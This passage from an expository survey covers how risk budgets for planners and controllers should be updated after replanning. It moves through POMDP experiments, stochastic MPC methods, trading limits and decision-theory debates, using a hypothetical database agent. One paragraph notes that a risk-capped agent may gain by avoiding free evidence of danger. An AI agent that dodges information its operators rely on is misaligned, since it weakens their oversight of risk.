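| Problem | Ex ante plan: runs over limit | Ex ante plan: reward | Replanned: runs over limit | Replanned: reward | Recursive: reward |
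|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave rover | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.7 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The three-tunnel problem is a larger version of the cave problem. The tunnel with the highest reward has an 80% chance of rocks. The ex ante planner entered it about half the time even when its readings showed rocks, while the recursive method never did. The recursive method earned 36% less than the ex ante planner and caused less than half as much damage.

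The most surprising result in the table is that the replanning planner went over the limit in five of the six problems, even though it kept a charge ledger by updating its remaining allowance after every action. Each new plan only had to meet the limit on average, so it could gamble again on a coin toss or on good news later. A ledger therefore doesn't prevent overruns if the planner treats the remaining budget as another ex ante limit.

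The recursive method earned 17% less reward than the original ex ante plans in the cave and between 2% and 39% less in rock sampling. Some of the difference may come from the software rather than the rule. When Ho and colleagues raised the limits high enough to have no effect, their program still scored −1.4 on the tiger problem, where an ordinary planner scored 1.93. With the limits raised this way, the two matched on the small rock-sampling problem, so the 37% loss there more likely comes from the stricter rule.

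Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) instead changed the penalty for risk in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*. Planners that choose their actions during the task often use one penalty throughout, which can make them short-sighted. Letting the penalty depend on what had happened so far led to safer outcomes in a toy example and two large problems.

### Trading limits

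Finance has had a similar debate over value-at-risk limits, which cap the probability of losing more than a stated amount. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found that investors under such a limit often hold more risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur. *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints* (2007) criticizes their model for calculating the limit only at the start. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* reports that these concerns disappear in a dynamically consistent model.

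But rechecking a limit doesn't always restrain a trader. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) considers traders who don't bear the worst losses themselves, and so may welcome a small chance of an enormous loss. If an asset's expected excess return is above a certain threshold relative to its volatility, a continually rechecked value-at-risk limit doesn't restrict how much of it they can buy. A cap on the size of the risky position does restrain them.

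### When no action meets the limit

After bad luck, a conditional limit may be impossible to meet. Suppose the database agent has a remaining risk budget of 0.6% and is halfway through a set of linked changes when it finds a corrupted table. Continuing carries a 2% risk of losing the data, reversing the changes carries 1.5%, and leaving the database as it is carries 3%, so every option exceeds the limit.

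A planner can try to keep the agent out of states where no action is admissible. Ho and colleagues assign an infinite cost to any such state, which rules out every action that might lead there, however small the chance. Gan and Mandal likewise bar any action that could lead to a state with no acceptable continuation. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, work backwards from the last step and allow an action only if the agent could still meet its target from every state that might follow. Their planner also accounts for errors in its model of the world, and under one standard measure of those errors, it has to treat every state as a possible next state.

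These rules can forbid too much. They forbid the first database change even if it has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the corrupted table. If the corruption might be exposed whatever the agent does, no plan satisfies the rules, as in Haviv's example when every run has to meet the limit.

The operator therefore needs a fallback. When Ho and colleagues' program finds no admissible action, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost and records that it can no longer guarantee the limit. Under this rule, the database agent would reverse its changes, which carries a 1.5% risk. That would put it 0.9 percentage points over its risk budget, and it would have to keep choosing the least risky option until the job ended or someone granted it a new budget.

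The operator should include the fallback in the risk estimated at the start. If one job in a hundred ends up with the corrupted table, reversing the changes adds 0.015 percentage points to the risk of the whole plan. Alternatively, the operator can give the unlucky branch a larger budget in advance, as *Beyond Hard Constraints* does, and the lucky branch a smaller one. The agent can then stay within its budget in both cases, but people exposed to the unlucky branch are subject to a higher risk limit than everyone else.

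## How do control engineers update a risk limit during a mission?

Control engineers have several methods, each with a proof, for updating a risk limit during a mission. Some keep applying the limit to the risk as judged from the start of the mission. Others require each new plan to be about as safe as the old plan would be if continued from the current state. None restores the full original limit just because a risky step went well.

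Engineers had to settle how to update a risk limit because model predictive control, their standard method for vehicles, buildings and factories, makes a new plan after every step.

After bad luck, a controller, like the database agent with the corrupted table, may find that no plan meets the limit. For example, if someone opens a door on a freezing day, the room may get too cold for a heating controller to warm it up by the next step. Engineers call a controller recursively feasible if, after finding an acceptable plan at the start, it can always find another later.

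If disturbances have a known maximum size, an engineer can guarantee this by planning for the largest one. But many models assume that disturbances follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum, so engineers often add a recovery mode or soften the limit. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* that after these repairs, the controller is often no longer guaranteed to meet the original limit.

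### Limits on each step and on the whole mission

Suppose a delivery robot has a route of 100 steps, and its operator wants a 90% chance that it finishes without hitting anything. This is a mission-wide limit. A stage-wise limit instead caps the chance of a collision at each step separately.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, work out how strict a stage-wise limit must be to guarantee a mission-wide one. If the mission has N steps and must be safe with probability S, it is enough for each step to be safe with probability

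s = (N − 1)/N + S/N.

For the robot, this is 0.99 + 0.009, or 99.9%. The formula divides the permitted 10% risk equally among 100 steps. If the limit were 90% at each step and the steps were independent, the robot could finish safely as rarely as about three times in 100,000.

The 99.9% requirement is usually too strict, because adding up the risks of each step overstates the total when failures overlap. A robot that strays into a flower bed at step 40 is probably still there at step 41, and the sum counts that failure twice. The per-step requirement also gets closer to 100% as missions get longer, reaching 99.99% for 1,000 steps.

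Engineers still use stage-wise limits because they are easier to calculate. The calculation requires only where the robot might be at one moment, whereas a mission-wide limit depends on every path it might follow. A stage-wise limit may also be what the operator wants. An office tenant, for example, can tolerate one cold hour but cares how often the room is cold. The mission-wide limit is the relevant one for a catastrophe, which can happen only once.

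### Comparing each new plan with the old one

Huang and colleagues use a racetrack example to show what goes wrong if a controller reapplies the original mission-wide limit during a mission. A driver faces two sharp curves and accepts a 10% chance of crashing. The risk is 10% at 100 mph on the first curve and 10% at 90 mph on the second, and 70 mph is safe on both. The planner takes the first curve at 100 and intends to take the second at 70. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner replans with a fresh 10% limit and takes the second at 90. Replanning this way raises the overall chance of a crash from 10% to 19%.

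Wang and Gros replace the fresh limit with a comparison. Before adopting a new plan at step k, the controller calculates how likely the old plan would be to finish safely from the state it has now reached. The new plan must then be safe with probability at least

S(k) = γ × P(the old plan finishes safely from here),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses in advance. Take γ = 1 first. After the first curve, the old plan is to drive at 70, which carries no risk. The new plan must therefore carry none either, and the total stays at 10%.

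The rule is recursively feasible because the old plan always passes the test. It also preserves the original guarantee. If each new plan is at least as safe as the one it replaces in the state where the controller switches, then switching can't lower the average chance of success over all those states.

Setting γ slightly below 1 gives the controller some freedom to accept a riskier plan, but the engineer must then start with a safer plan than the operator requires. With a first plan that is 98% safe and ten replans at γ = 0.99, the guarantee for the whole mission is 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.6%. The engineer chooses γ before the mission, so it doesn't depend on how any step turns out.

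The rule tightens the risk limit after good luck and loosens it after bad luck, which may seem backwards. In the earlier database example with a 1% limit, the planned work carries a 0.2% risk after a smooth rehearsal and a 1.8% risk after a troubled one. With γ = 1, a new plan made after a smooth rehearsal may carry at most a 0.2% risk, so the agent may not switch to a faster method with a 0.8% risk, even though that is below the original limit. After a troubled rehearsal, the agent may adopt a plan with a 1.5% risk, because the old plan was riskier.

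This follows from the ex ante limit, under which the low risk after a smooth rehearsal has already offset the high risk after a troubled one. But the rule also permits any risk the first plan allowed after bad luck. A version of the rule that limits expected damage would let the cave rover enter the rocky tunnel, because the original plan allowed it.

The rule can also keep later plans more cautious than necessary. If the old plan happens to be far safer than the operator requires, the next one must be nearly as safe. Using the figures above, Wang and Gros simulated an object that had to move to a target over 11 steps while staying within position and speed limits. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, although the guarantee was only 88.6%.

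They attribute the gap to how their program checks a plan. It draws random sequences of disturbances and requires the plan to be safe under every one. For the first plan, their formula requires about 2,480 sequences, and a plan that passes so many tests is usually much safer than 98%. The comparison then carried most of that extra safety forward, and the required safety stayed at about 99% at every later step.

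### Keeping the limit at time zero

Engineers can also avoid an impossible limit by never judging it from the current state. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) takes this approach for stage-wise limits. Its controller tracks both a planned path and the vehicle's actual position. A steering rule pulls the vehicle back towards the path whenever a disturbance pushes it away. Because this rule never changes, the engineer can calculate in advance how far the vehicle is likely to drift, and keep the path that far inside the limits.

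In one test, the vehicle's speed must stay within 3 units with a probability of at least 80% at each step. The calculated drift is at most 1.53 units with that probability, so the planned speed must stay within 1.47 units.

When the controller replans, it starts the new path where the old plan expected the vehicle to be, even if the vehicle is somewhere else. The rest of the old path therefore still satisfies the limits. The controller uses the vehicle's measured position only in its objective, to choose the best path among those that satisfy the limits. Hewing and colleagues call this indirect feedback.

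Luck doesn't change the safety margin under this method. If a gust pushes the vehicle to a speed of 5, the vehicle may be almost certain to exceed the limit at the next step. The plan is still allowed because the engineer has already counted such gusts in the permitted 20%. Similarly, Hewing and colleagues simulate a building whose rooms must be between 20°C and 23.5°C with 90% probability. On an unusually cold night, the chance of a cold room may be well above 10% for several hours. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average over all the weather that was possible under the model at the start.

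In the vehicle test, a controller that didn't use measurements to choose its path performed worse than indirect feedback, with an average cost of 10.41 compared with 7.76. Both stayed well within the risk limit. At the worst step, 8% of the indirect-feedback runs were too fast, while the limit allowed 20%.

Indirect feedback limits risk less well when the model is wrong. Hewing and colleagues repeated the test with a motor only a fifth as strong as the controller assumed. The worst rate of speeding under indirect feedback rose to 19.8%, just under the permitted 20%. A controller that restarted its path from the measured position whenever it could kept the rate to 11.0%, but performed much worse on the control objective. They then added a penalty to indirect feedback for plans that were likely to break the limit, judging from the current measurement. This lowered its rate to 11.3% and kept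 the guarantee that applies when the model is correct.

### Starting again from a measurement

Restarting the path from the measured position has an obvious attraction after good luck. If a disturbance has carried the vehicle somewhere safer than planned, a path that starts there can take advantage of it. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the controller choose any point between the two:

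start = (1 − λ) × predicted state + λ × measured state.

With λ = 0 this is indirect feedback, and with λ = 1 the controller discards its old prediction. Earlier methods allowed only these two values. Köhler and Zeilinger let the controller choose any λ from 0 to 1 at each step. They prove that it still meets the limit if the disturbances and safety margins are symmetric and, roughly speaking, small disturbances are more likely than large ones. Under these conditions, moving the path closer to the vehicle never increases the chance of a large drift later.

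The gain was modest in a simulation of a warehouse that adjusts its stock at each step and must keep the adjustment within a set size at least 80.6% of the time. Relative to the cost of a simple fixed rule, the cost was 83.0% with indirect feedback, 82.3% with switching between the two extremes, and 82.0% with free interpolation. All three met the limit about 83% of the time. Restarting from the measurement whenever possible raised the cost to 153%, because it kept the adjustments within the limit more often than necessary.

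Many published methods restart more freely. When a new plan from the measured state is acceptable, they adopt it and begin counting from zero. Otherwise, they keep the old plan. Köhler and Zeilinger explain why this isn't guaranteed to be safe, even though every plan met the limit when the controller adopted it.

Suppose a plan has a 10% risk, which is the limit. Halfway through, the controller learns that the risk is now either zero or 20%, with equal probability. If it is zero, the controller switches to a more ambitious plan with a 10% risk. If it is 20%, no acceptable plan exists, so the controller keeps the old one. The overall risk is then 15%. Because the controller replaces plans that have had good luck, the plans it keeps have a higher average risk than when it adopted them.

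Köhler and Zeilinger's own method depends on safety margins that are larger than necessary. In one of their examples, a quantity must stay above −2 at least 81.4% of the time, and the controller saves money by letting it drift lower. The margin is symmetric, so it allows for equally large drifts in both directions, even though upward drifts are harmless here. As a result, only half of the permitted 18.6% is a real violation. After a lucky upward disturbance, the controller restarts from the higher value and uses some of the unneeded margin to save money.

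With a tighter margin that covered only downward drifts, indirect feedback matched the 81.4% requirement exactly, but both methods that restart from measurements failed to meet it. Restarting after good luck had been safe with the symmetric margin only because that margin reserved more than the limit required.

### Carrying forward each step's probability

Indirect feedback relies on a fixed steering rule. Controllers perform better if they can also revise how they will respond to future disturbances, but then the engineer can no longer calculate the drift in advance. Bartos and colleagues combined indirect feedback with such revisions in a simulation of a heated room, where the temperature had to be above 21°C with 70% probability at every step. With this combination, the room was too cold at the worst step in all 5,000 runs.

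Their own method compares old and new plans, as Wang and Gros do, but separately for each future step. Suppose the plan made at noon gives a 70% chance that the room will be warm enough at 3 p.m. By 1 p.m. the weather has turned colder than expected and the same plan gives only 55%, so a new plan must give at least 55% for 3 p.m. If milder weather had instead raised the old plan's chance to 85%, the new plan would have to give at least that.

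In the heating test, the method kept the room above 21°C in at least 69.4% of runs at every step, which is as close to 70% as one can expect from 5,000 runs. An older, much more cautious method did so in at least 91.2% of runs and had slightly higher heating costs.

But replanning itself barely lowered the heating cost in this version. It scored −18.86, where lower is better, compared with −18.85 for a controller that kept its first plan throughout. Bartos and colleagues had required each new plan to end the same way as the old one, which left little room for improvement. When they relaxed this requirement, the score improved to −19.65.

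Carrying probabilities forward can remove a limit. Suppose the heater also has a power limit that it may exceed with a small probability, and a severe cold spell makes the old plan certain to exceed it at the current step. The new plan only has to match the old plan's chance of staying within the limit, which is now zero, so it may use any amount of power. The original guarantee still holds because it permitted occasional violations such as this one.

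That is acceptable if all violations are equally bad, but going slightly over a power limit is very different from burning out the heater. In *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the severity of violations as well as their frequency. One measure they consider is conditional value-at-risk, which averages the losses over, for example, the worst 5% of cases. They prove that with indirect feedback, the controller always has an acceptable plan and meets this kind of limit as judged from the start.

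### A budget with a fixed top-up

The truck planner of Huang and colleagues doesn't compare plans. It keeps a charge ledger and adds a fixed amount at every step. If the starting budget is ρ and the top-up is δ, the chance of a collision within the first T steps is at most

ρ + δT.

To cap the risk of a single trip, an operator sets δ to zero. For a truck that runs indefinitely, the operator can instead set ρ to zero and choose δ to cap how fast risk builds up. The top-up is the same after a near miss as after an uneventful step and, unlike a reset, doesn't grow with the amount of risk just taken.

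The planner always has an acceptable option, an emergency stop, because the risk it subtracts for each move already covers stopping. The truck then waits until the traffic clears or the top-ups have accumulated. This works because Huang and colleagues count a stationary truck as safe, even if another vehicle hits it. The database agent has no equivalent safe stop halfway through a set of linked changes, since stopping there may be the most dangerous option.

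In their first experiment, a bus-sized vehicle crosses a junction while another turns left in front of it. The risk budget is 1% with no top-up, and each planner makes 1,000 simulated trips.

| Planner | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, never revised | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans, but assumes it will learn nothing more | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, and assumes the most likely observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
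| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used all of its allowed risk and had the second-lowest cost. Huang and colleagues conclude that the third planner violated the limit, but it had 15 collisions where the limit allowed 10, and the excess could easily be due to chance. The second planner resets its limit at every step, but this did no harm here because the junction contains only one risky event.

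A second experiment used three vehicles, one of which might turn or go straight, and a risk budget of one in a million. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the second planner's in the table. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trips, but that is too few trips to confirm a one-in-a-million limit. Support for the limit comes from the proof and the accuracy of the risk estimates.

Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles. The truck replanned 20 times a second, starting with a risk budget of one in 100,000 and adding one in a million at each step. The truck stayed within this budget and used most of it at the turn, where the risk was worth taking.

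Even tiny top-ups add up over time. At one in a million per step, they add one percentage point to the permitted risk over 10,000 steps. If each of the truck's plans counts as a step, that takes a little over eight minutes. An operator who uses top-ups therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable over a year of driving as well as over one manoeuvre.

### Making the allowance part of the state

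With the methods so far, a controller replaces one plan with another. Other methods search for a single plan that is time-consistent.

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, show that adding a probability limit to a planning problem generally destroys dynamic consistency if the planner applies the same limit at every later date. They call that choice naive. They attribute the problem to the information the planner uses to make decisions. Planners normally decide from the current state, such as the water level behind a dam. With a probability limit, the best decision at one water level also depends on what the plan would have done at all the others.

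Their 2010 solution adds the whole probability distribution of water levels, as predicted from the start, to the planner's information. This restores time-consistency in theory. But a distribution over a continuous range of levels takes infinitely many numbers to describe, so no computer can solve the problem exactly.

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) replaces the distribution with a single number for each limit, the remaining allowance. The paper's example is a dam that has to meet a probability limit at the end of the planning period.

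Suppose the manager of such a dam is allowed a 10% chance of ending the year with too little water. Spring is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the manager then decides how much water to release over the summer to generate electricity. Holding back enough water to lower the risk by one percentage point reduces generation by 5 units after a dry spring, but by only 1 unit after a wet one.

The manager does better by allowing an 18% risk after a dry spring and 2% after a wet one than by allowing 10% in both cases. This gains 40 units in dry years and loses 8 in wet years, for an average gain of 16, and the average risk is still 10%.

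Carpentier and colleagues write the rule for the allowance Z as

Z(next) = Z + V,

where the planner chooses the change V for each possible piece of news, subject to one condition. Before the news arrives, the average of V must be zero. Here V is +8 percentage points for a dry spring and −8 for a wet one. A quantity of this kind, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is a martingale.

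At the end of the year, the allowance must be at least 100% if the reservoir is too low and at least zero if it isn't. This turns a limit on a probability into a condition that must hold in every case. Because the allowance still averages 10% across all cases, it can end the year at 100% or more in at most 10% of them, so the reservoir can be too low in at most 10% of cases.

The planner now bases its decisions on both the water level and the allowance. If the manager solves the problem again in summer after a dry spring, with a limit of 18%, the original summer plan is still the best. One calculation also covers every possible starting limit, whereas the 2010 method needs a new calculation whenever the limit changes.

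The same rule applies to a step that could itself cause a catastrophe, where it gives the same result as the survival formula. The allowance falls if the data survive the first database change and rises to 100% if the change destroys them, which only means that the permitted catastrophe has happened.

Carpentier and colleagues adapted this method from continuous time, where random disturbances arrive at every instant. If P is the allowed probability and B is the random disturbance, modelled as Brownian motion, the rule becomes

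dP = α dB.

The planner chooses α, which sets how strongly the allowance reacts to the latest disturbance and in which direction. For the dam, α would make the allowance rise when less rain falls than expected. The equation has no other term, so P does not rise or fall on average. P must stay between 0 and 1, so α has to shrink to zero as P approaches either end.

If the planner kept α at zero all year, the allowance would stay at 10%. This would permit no risk, because a failure requires an allowance of 100% at the end of the year. A planner therefore has to let the allowance change with luck to use a probability limit at all.

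The method makes an ex ante limit time-consistent without making it conditional. The cave rover's allowance would rise after a rocky reading, so the rover would still enter the rocky tunnel. An operator who objects to that has to cap the increase.

Mission-wide limits are harder to handle this way. Wang and Gros (2022) find an exact solution in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, but their planner has to keep track of an extra function rather than an extra number, which makes the calculation much more difficult.

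Wang and Gros also find that the planner needs no extra information if the operator sets a fixed price of risk instead of a limit, so that each percentage point of failure probability counts as, say, $1,000 of cost. The planner can then work backwards from the end as usual, since the average of the penalties equals the penalty on the average risk. Its best decision depends only on the current state, not on the risks it has already taken or how they turned out. But the operator has to choose the price, and Wang and Gros warn that this is hard because a high price can make the controller too cautious, while a low one can leave the mission with a high risk of failure.

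## What does decision theory say about risks already run?

Under expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a decision-maker should ignore risks already run and weigh only what can still happen. A cap on the probability of catastrophe conflicts with this because it makes the next choice depend on risks already run.

Suppose the database agent has two changes to make under its 1% cap. The first carries a 0.4% risk of losing the data and brings 20 units of benefit. The agent can make the second by a slow method, with a 0.3% risk and 10 units of benefit, or by a fast method, with a 0.8% risk and 16 units. Before either change is made, the cap allows the first change followed by the slow method, for a total risk of about 0.7%, but not the first change followed by the fast method, for a total of about 1.2%. Once the first change has succeeded, the fast method's 0.8% risk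 is below the cap on its own, and the operator has to decide whether the earlier 0.4% still counts.

An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a value, multiplies each value by its probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. Let p be the risk of the first change, u the value of losing the data at that point, and V the expected value of everything that follows a success. The whole plan is worth

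p·u + (1 − p)·V.

The agent's later choices affect only V, so the method that makes V largest also makes the whole sum largest. The agent therefore prefers the same method before the first change as after it. If losing the data would lose 1,000 units, the fast method's extra half a percentage point of risk reduces expected value by 5 units, but the method gains 6, so the agent uses it. If losing the data would lose 2,000 units, the reduction is 10 units and the agent uses the slow method. The 0.4% makes no difference in either case.

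### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational decision-maker must choose in this way. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language summary of the argument, which Claude wrote and Hammond endorsed. One premise of Hammond's argument is that only consequences matter, so if two decision problems make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. Another is that what people do at a choice point doesn't depend on how they got there, so they can treat the remaining choices as a new problem. Hammond also requires the decision rule to cover every possible finite sequence of choices and chance events.

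An operator with a 1% cap can't meet all of these conditions. If the second change were the only one, the operator would pick the fast method. Since history doesn't matter, the operator must also pick it after the first change has succeeded. Fixing the whole plan in advance makes the same consequences achievable, so the advance plan must also use the fast method for the second change, but under the cap it uses the slow one.

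Hammond derived the independence axiom from these premises. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another must keep that preference when each is combined with the same third possibility at the same probability. Here the third possibility is that the first change destroys the data. Preferences that obey the axiom are separable, which means a person can rank the options in one event without considering what would have happened in another.

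Another premise is that a tiny change in the odds can't suddenly make an acceptable choice unacceptable. Together with the others, it implies that the person maximises expected utility. A cap also violates this premise, because it allows a plan with a 0.999% risk but forbids the same plan at 1.001%.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the case in terms of regret, using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, so adding it now would be a mistake he could predict. Hammond doesn't count an unlucky result of a well-chosen gamble as such a mistake. If the first database change had destroyed the data, that alone wouldn't show that the agent should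 have refused to make it.

Under Hammond's argument, past risk can matter only as part of the consequences, whose description must include anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret and sunk costs. Suppose the operator promised customers that the total risk would stay below 1%. If the agent then uses the fast method successfully, the data are safe but the operator has broken the promise. The 0.4% matters here because it determines whether the promise was broken.

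The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* warns that people can redescribe outcomes in this way to excuse any violation of expected-utility theory. The redescription is convincing only if the operator has an independent reason to care about the added consequence, such as a promise to customers, and not just a wish to make the risk accounts balance.

### Why no fixed cost of catastrophe can reproduce a cap

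In the example, no cost assigned to losing the data would produce the same behaviour as the cap. An operator who would choose the fast method for a job that consisted only of the second change accepts an extra 0.5 percentage points of risk for 6 units, which implies that losing the data costs less than 1,200 units. Refusing the same exchange when the first change comes before it implies that the cost is more than 1,200 units.

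With a cap, the benefit an agent requires before taking more risk depends on how close it is to the limit. Well below a 1% cap, the agent has no reason to reduce its risk and would accept another 0.3% to gain a single unit. At the limit, no benefit is large enough to justify any more. The agent's next choice therefore depends on the risk it has already run, which is also why Haviv's process violated Bellman's principle.

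### Machina's reply

Many people's preferences aren't separable either. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito describes an example by Howard Raiffa in which someone draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, they win a fixed prize. If it's white, they choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

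After a white ball is drawn, the size of the orange prize doesn't affect an expected-utility maximiser's choice. But in the Allais paradox, which poses equivalent one-off choices, most people prefer the certain $1 million if an orange ball would also pay $1 million, and the gamble if an orange ball would pay nothing. The risk they will take therefore depends on the orange prize, even though a white ball rules that prize out.

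The economist Mark Machina defended such preferences in 1989. Critics had assumed that, partway through a sequence of choices, people would ignore past risks and apply their original preferences to what was left. Machina replied that a past risk is gone in the sense of "consumed", "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". Someone who considers the whole original gamble at every later point will still want to carry out the original plan.

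Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one, because a toss gives both a chance. She tosses, and her daughter wins. If only the future counts, the mother should now prefer tossing again to giving her daughter the treat, for the same reason she preferred tossing to picking. This would be true after every toss, so she would never hand over the treat. In Machina's view, she can stop after one toss because her son has already had his chance.

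Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain what would be wrong with a second toss. If the mother tosses again when her daughter wins but not when her son does, the son has a 75% chance of the treat and the daughter only 25%. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the daughter owns the treat once she has won it.

The same reasoning applies to the database. A second toss raises the son's overall chance from 50% to 75%, even though each toss is fair. Switching to the fast method after a success raises the overall risk from 0.7% to 1.2%, even though each change carries a risk of at most 1%. In both cases, someone who looks only at the next step misses the increase.

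Critics can object that Machina makes a decision depend on events that can no longer happen. Suppose two operators have identical databases, options and caps, but one has just survived a 0.4% risk and the other hasn't run any. Machina's approach can require them to choose different methods, even though their data and prospects are the same. It also requires them to agree on how far back to count past risks, since both may have survived many before this job began.

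Whether the past should matter depends partly on whether a chance has value in itself. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it can. On their view, the mother gave both children a valuable chance when she tossed the coin, and ignoring the result would take it away. Similarly, a customer might consider being exposed to a 0.4% risk bad in itself, even though the records survived. But if the operator owns all the data and doesn't mind the exposure itself, it is harder to explain why the earlier risk should count against the fast method.

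*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects the usual complaint about non-separable preferences, which is that people who have them end up badly off by their own standards in some sequences of choices. It argues that critics can't establish that these choices are irrational if the person's attitude to uncertain prospects is one of their ends, rather than only a means to good outcomes. An operator can use this defence if the 1% total is itself a commitment, but needs a different one if they adopted the cap only as a rough way to avoid losing data.

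### Foreseeing a change of mind

If the agent reapplies the 1% limit after every success, it will be tempted to abandon its own plan. A myopic agent doesn't foresee this. It plans to make the first change and then use the slow method, but switches to the fast method once the first change has succeeded. Its total risk is 1.2%, which it would have rejected at the start.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when it plans. It knows it will use the fast method after a success, so it rules out "first change, then slow method" as a plan it won't follow. "First change, then fast method" exceeds the cap. It therefore skips the first change and makes the second by the fast method, which brings 16 units of benefit at a 0.8% risk. "First change, then slow method" would have brought 30 units at a 0.7% risk, so the sophisticated agent gets less benefit and runs more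 risk.

Defenders of sophisticated choice reply that a planner has to choose among the plans it will actually follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. He knows he would stay on their island if free, so he has himself tied to the mast. He would do better if he could resist the song, but he can't, so it is wise to be tied up.

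The database operator can do something similar by revoking permission for the fast method before the first change, so that the agent can follow the better plan. A sophisticated agent should be willing to give up as much as 14 units to have that option removed.

It may also have a reason to avoid information. In the cave example, a rover with its sensor off could go through tunnel A and earn 12, while one that foresees turning away after a rocky reading takes tunnel B and earns 10. A free and fairly accurate reading therefore lowers its payoff by 2 units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents that depart from expected utility may give something up to avoid free evidence. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who has developed an alternative to expected utility theory, defends doing so. An operator who relies on an agent to look for danger has more reason to worry about this behavior.

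### Keeping the original plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can rationally be resolute. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently on reassessing later. The resolute database agent makes the first change, then uses the slow method, and gets 30 units at a 0.7% risk. Lotito considers McClennen's approach substantially the same as Machina's, although McClennen and Machina formalise it differently. A charge ledger produces the same behaviour, because it leaves 0.6% after the first change, too little for the fast method.

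Resolute choice seems to require an agent to act against its own preferences. If the agent now prefers the fast method, it seems to have no reason to use the slow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that choosing this way "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If the agent cares about keeping commitments, then it prefers the slow method after all, and it doesn't need a special theory of resolute choice.

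Bradley and Stefánsson accept much of this. They favour what Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice, in which the agent looks ahead as a sophisticated agent does, but correctly predicts that it will keep to the plan. The mother expects to give her daughter the treat because, once the coin has landed, she will see that ignoring the result would make the toss unfair. This works only where keeping to the plan preserves something worthwhile. In another of their examples, new information changes how much a person knows about the odds of a bet. They see less reason to keep to the plan there, because nothing of lasting value depends on it.

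A software agent doesn't need willpower to keep a plan, since its operator can have a separate program control the ledger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have a similar situation in mind, where the later "choice" isn't really free. But the operator can still override the program, and may feel the same temptation as the agent after a run of successes, so the rules for changing the budget have to account for that temptation.

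A resolute agent also sticks to bad plans, such as the cave rover's plan to enter tunnel A even after a rocky reading. An operator who dislikes this should adopt a conditional limit from the start, so that the best plan already includes turning away after such a reading.

Resolute agents can still respond to new information. Lotito defines dynamic consistency as carrying out the original plan in the absence of new information or involuntary error. The database agent's plan already specified what to do if the first change succeeded, so success alone is no reason to depart from it. A lower estimate of the fast method's risk can be a reason.

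### A fixed price of risk

An operator can avoid the problem by replacing the cap with a fixed rate for weighing risk against gain. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 10. A step that gains 3 units at a 0.2% risk has an expected loss of 2 units, so it is worth taking whether the agent has so far run no risk, 0.9%, or 5%.

Planners can derive such a price from the cap. Let C be the ordinary cost of a plan, F the event of a catastrophe and Δ the cap. The capped problem is to minimise the expected cost, E[C], while keeping P(F) at or below Δ. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the standard method, which adds a charge η for each unit of probability above the cap:

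L = E[C] + η(P(F) − Δ).

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and η, which can't be negative, is its multiplier. Now let 1_F be a number that equals 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is the probability of the catastrophe, so

L = E[C + η·1_F] − ηΔ.

Once η is fixed, the last term is constant and doesn't affect the choice of plan. The planner only has to minimise an expected loss in which a catastrophe counts as η. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so past risk no longer matters.

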